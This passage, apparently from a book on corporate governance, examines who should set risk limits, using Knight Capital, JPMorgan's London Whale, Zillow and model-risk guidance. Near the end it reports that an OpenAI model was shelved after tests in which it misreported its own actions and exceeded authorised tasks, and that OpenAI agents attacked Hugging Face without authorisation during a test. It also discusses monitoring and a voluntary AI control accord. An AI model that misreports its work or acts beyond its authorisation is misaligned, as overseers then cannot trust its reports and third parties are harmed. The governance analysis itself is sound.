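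A machine valuation could easily become the same kind of cover. It would look more objective than a banker's letter because a program has no fee that depends on the deal. But the managers would still supply the forecasts, and they could run the program thirty times in an evening and show the board only the result they liked. A banker can also give in to a client, but may refuse because their reputation is at risk.

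Independent directors could reduce this danger by fixing the main assumptions before any offer arrives and asking for a record of every run. They could then see how far the price depends on each assumption, which a fairness opinion seldom shows. But they could still ignore this information. The Activision directors approved $95 even though they allegedly knew that their own plan implied at least $113 with growth.

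### The vote and the work afterwards

Under section 251, holders of a majority of a company's outstanding shares must usually approve its merger. The section has several exceptions, which mainly affect buyers. For example, a buyer often merges a subsidiary with the target, and the section then gives the buyer's shareholders no vote. If the retailer were a Delaware company, its shareholders might have no say in whether it paid £1,667 million or £2,000 million.

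Shareholders can generally vote for any reason they like, so they are freer than directors to use software. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset managers would stop using the firms that advise investors how to vote and get help from an internal AI system instead. Such a system can apply a fund's voting policy to thousands of meetings, but it can't find facts that a company has left out of its documents. Holders of 69.9% of Trans Union's shares approved its sale, but their approval didn't protect the directors in court, because the directors hadn't told shareholders everything that mattered.

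After the merger, software can match the two chains' product codes and find shops that compete with each other. Managers also have to decide who loses their job, but the number of job cuts may already depend partly on the price the retailer paid. Suppose it pays £1,900 million for a chain that is worth £1,667 million on its own. At the same growth and discount rates, it has to save about £14 million a year to justify the other £233 million. If all of that comes from cutting jobs that cost £40,000 a year each, 350 jobs have to go. Employees have a claim to be heard before anyone dismisses them, so the board shouldn't pay the seller as if those savings were certain.

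### Dividing the work

| Stage | What software can do | What people should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Rank candidates | Whether to buy at all, and for what purpose |
| Valuation | Calculate values and show how each assumption changes them | The growth and discount rates |
| Due diligence | Read every contract and flag clauses | What the findings are worth, after checking a sample and the most valuable contracts |
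| Price | Suggest offers and predict replies | The limit, and each offer |
| Board approval | Summarise drafts and list the changes | Whether to approve the material terms |
| Shareholder vote | Apply an investor's voting policy | The policy, or the vote itself |
| Integration | Combine data and compare shops | Dismissals, after consultation |

Software could take over more of the valuation and contract checks as its track record improves. But the directors' right to approve the merger doesn't depend on how well they judge mergers.

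The best objection to this division is that it leaves people with the decisions they make badly. In a 2008 study, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives partly by how long they held options on their own company's shares. These executives' odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than those of others, and investors reacted worse to their deals. A program, which has no career ambitions, might reject some of those deals.

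A board can deal with part of this problem without giving up its vote. Before talks begin, it can write down the growth rate it expects and the highest price it will pay, and require a new vote to change either. A chief executive set on buying the rival chain would then have to persuade her colleagues to raise the growth rate from 3% to 4%, and they would see that this adds £333 million to what they might pay. The board could also require her to answer the program's objections in writing before it votes.

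The case for letting the program decide would be stronger if it had a record of choosing better acquisitions than people do. Such a record will be hard to establish, because large acquisitions are rare and take years to judge.

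## Who should decide how much risk a company takes?

A board can limit its negotiators by writing down the highest price it will pay before merger talks begin. Companies that trade shares or lend money have to control most of their decisions with limits set in advance, because their software makes far more decisions than people could approve individually. It therefore matters who sets the limits and whether the software stops when it reaches one.

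### Appetite, limits and acts

A company's *risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take to achieve its aims. A *limit* expresses this as a figure that someone can check, such as the most a trader may hold in one currency. Each action, such as a purchase of dollars, should stay within the limit.

Suppose the retailer pays its suppliers in dollars and lets a program buy dollars early when it expects them to become more expensive. The board accepts that this may lose more than £10 million, but only in one year out of a hundred. If yearly changes in the exchange rate follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the largest position the program may hold is

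*P* = £10 million / (2.33σ)

because only 1% of outcomes are worse than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. If σ is 8%, the limit is about £54 million. If σ is 4%, it is about £107 million. The board's appetite is the same in both cases, but whoever lowers the estimate from 8% to 4% lets the program hold twice as many dollars.

Software can estimate σ, perhaps better than the retailer's treasurer can, but no data will tell it how much the board should be willing to lose. Finance theory has a formula for that too. In a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, an investor should put a share of her wealth equal to

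μ / (γσ²)

into a risky asset, where μ is the return she expects above a safe investment and γ measures how much she dislikes risk. If μ is 4% and σ is 20%, she should invest everything when γ is 1 and only a quarter when γ is 4. The directors have to set γ on the owners' behalf, just as they set the value of keeping a job.

Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so when a gamble bankrupts a company, its lenders, staff and customers bear part of the loss. For this reason, regulators set how much capital banks must hold rather than letting each board choose how likely its bank is to fail. A board's authority over risk is strongest when the company can cover its own losses.

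### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had updated the software for a new trading programme that began that morning. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

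Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, without retesting Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it therefore sent out smaller orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

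Nobody could have approved those trades individually. The software made about 1,500 a second, and a person spending one second on each would have needed 46 days without sleep. Waiting for approval would also have ruined the legitimate trades, since prices can change in a fraction of a second.

Knight did have people on the loop. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, its systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed that limit in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, gave no alarm, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't stop the orders.

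The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so Power Peg started up on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect from the market before looking for the fault.

Knight's managers had accepted the risk of running a very fast system whose limits couldn't stop it, whether or not they thought of it that way, but no one at the company decided that morning to take positions worth $6.65 billion. The managers had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The technician who missed a server made an ordinary mistake, and it would be unfair to say he was the one who risked $460 million.

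### Limits and stop buttons

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the agency had adopted in 2010. Under the rule, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. He hadn't noticed the drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error. Better wording would have done little to help, because the reviews behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) announced as the first enforcement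 action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss.

Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also check orders against price and size limits before sending them, and have monitoring that produces alerts within five seconds.

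A cancel button wouldn't have undone the trades that Knight had already made, and somebody would still have had to press it. If losses grow by *r* a minute, an alert takes *a* minutes and a person takes another *b* minutes to act, the firm loses about

*r*(*a* + *b*)

At Knight's loss rate of $10 million a minute, waiting five seconds for an alert costs less than $1 million, but ten minutes of discussion costs $100 million. A limit that automatically blocks orders removes most of *b*. For faults that no limit catches, staff need to be allowed to press the button before they know what's wrong.

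Automatic stops can do harm too. When American share prices plunged on 6 May 2010, many firms' trading programs paused, and the shortage of buyers made some prices fall further. A tight limit also blocks good trades on busy days. People can weigh these harms when they set the limits, because they can take a week to test different figures on past trading days.

### The London Whale

In early 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers pay their debts. Bruno Iksil, whom other traders called the London Whale, traded them from London. The bank changed how it measured risk, and a position that had exceeded its limit then appeared to be within it.

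The bank measured such positions by *value at risk*, a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only one day in twenty. In January the office's figure rose so much that the whole bank exceeded its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, though it held the same positions. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the portfolio had tripled in size during the first three months of the year. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

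JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand, and that one formula was wrong. The modeller had meant to measure the change in a rate by dividing the difference between the old and new rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet gives 4/204, or 2.0%, instead of 4/102, or 3.9%. This error probably halved the volatility that went into the model. In the retailer's formula, halving σ doubles the position the program may hold.

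The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the office's managers let the trading continue, so the model did not mislead everyone. The traders and those managers took the risk. But the new model stopped a warning that had reached the chief executive, and its designer worked for the office that wanted room to take more risk, though JPMorgan's directors never voted to let the office take twice as much.

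### Zillow's offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It relied on a pricing model to forecast what each house would sell for. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in a single quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected.

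The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow's executives wanted to buy houses faster and decided to offer well above what the model and the company's own analysts estimated they were worth. Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. If these accounts are right, managers took much of the risk by overriding the model, and describing what happened as a failure of the algorithm, as people often do, leaves out their part in it.

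The model may not have been good either. Even if its valuations are right on average, a company that buys houses can overpay, because owners have information about their houses that the model lacks and are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose a model values half of all houses $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three-quarters of the houses the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by $10,000 on average. Adding $10,000 to every offer would double the average overpayment to $20,000, even if the same owners accepted.

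A board may decide that faster growth is worth such a loss, but it can do so only if managers present the higher offers as a decision about risk instead of hiding them among adjustments to a model. The board can also limit the damage by capping the number of unsold houses, which doesn't require it to judge any house price. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in its last full quarter of buying and sold 3,032, so a cap would have stopped the buying early, whether the model or the managers had set the prices too high.

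### Effective challenge

American bank regulators have a name for what was missing at JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, asked banks to subject their models to *effective challenge*. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need three things:

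- *Incentives*: they should be separate from the people who build the model, and their pay and the bank's culture should encourage criticism.
- *Competence*: they need enough technical knowledge to analyse the model.
- *Influence*: they need authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers, so that someone acts on what they find.

The regulators didn't expect a model's users to provide this challenge by themselves, noting that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The office whose value at risk halved overnight stood to benefit from that result.

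The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan adopted the new model, which a separate review group at the bank had approved. JPMorgan's inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the office to meet its traders' deadline, and that they may have been more willing to overlook the model's faults as a result.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, which should come from people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change, but the definition no longer mentions pay. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

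The new guidance also covers less than its title suggests. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory. It would still cover JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, even on a spreadsheet, because the model produced statistical estimates, but it probably wouldn't cover code like Power Peg, even at a large bank. The regulators also left out generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so if a bank's treasurer asks a chatbot how much risk to take, the guidance on effective challenge doesn't apply to the chatbot. The regulators still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for such systems and, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), promised to ask for information about banks' use of them "in the near future".

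### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

People have time to decide whether to release each AI model, because the decision doesn't have to be made within a fraction of a second. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in tests for deceptive behaviour, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

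OpenAI set that bar, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed, and it would also have earned the money from the release. A similar mix of roles at JPMorgan helped an office loosen its own limit, but OpenAI held back its product. This put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, launched a new model on the same day. A company that sets its own bar can lower it when a rival is ahead.

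AI systems can also be dangerous before release. During a test that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation, and none of the platform's owners or users had agreed to take part. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes, whereas European trading firms are allowed five seconds. Agents usually work more slowly than trading programs, but hundreds of them can still take many actions in 15 minutes.

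The main reason not to let a company decide how much risk it takes is that outsiders may bear most of the loss. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $1,000 billion of damage. The developer is worth $100 billion and can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is $1 billion and the release looks profitable. But the expected damage is $10 billion, so society should expect a net loss unless users gain more than $8 billion beyond what they pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this weakness of liability in 1986 and called it the *judgment-proof problem*.

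These figures are invented, and no one can estimate the 1% with much confidence. Companies also care about their reputations, and their staff may care about the public, which could explain why OpenAI held its model back. But the example shows why a board's honest judgment about its own company's risk isn't enough. In 2024, OpenAI's board gave one of its committees the authority to delay releases. That committee can protect the public only if its members consider losses the company would never have to pay.

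### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
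2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for most of this. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

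None of this is legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that a separate federal framework for reviewing advanced models, which Trump ordered in June, is also voluntary.

The accord could still improve how companies decide. An auditor can find a fault that the developers missed, and a director who has received a written warning can't later say she didn't know. But each company hires its own auditor, much as a board hires the bank that calls a merger price fair. The accord also doesn't prescribe a common testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Without a common method, a promise to stay within a limit means little, because a company could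 change its test, as JPMorgan's office changed its model. The committee also needs members who understand the tests and can hold a model back. Otherwise they may sign reports on controls that nobody has tried to break, as Knight's chief executive did.

Some laws bind developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can make them restrict or withdraw a model. In the United States, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports. Otherwise, OpenAI could largely decide for itself whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra in America.

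A company should decide how much of its own money to risk on a model. It doesn't have the same authority to decide how much danger strangers should face, so a legislature, or a regulator acting for one, should set that level. Officials know less about the models than the developers do, would take too long, and may want their own country's companies to win. Those are good reasons not to have them approve every update, and the market access rule doesn't require that of the SEC either. Brokers choose their own thresholds, within reason, and the regulator can punish them if the thresholds fail to stop an order. A law on AI could start in the same way, by requiring each developer to state, before training a model, which test results would prevent its release, and then to let an evaluator it can't dismiss run the tests.
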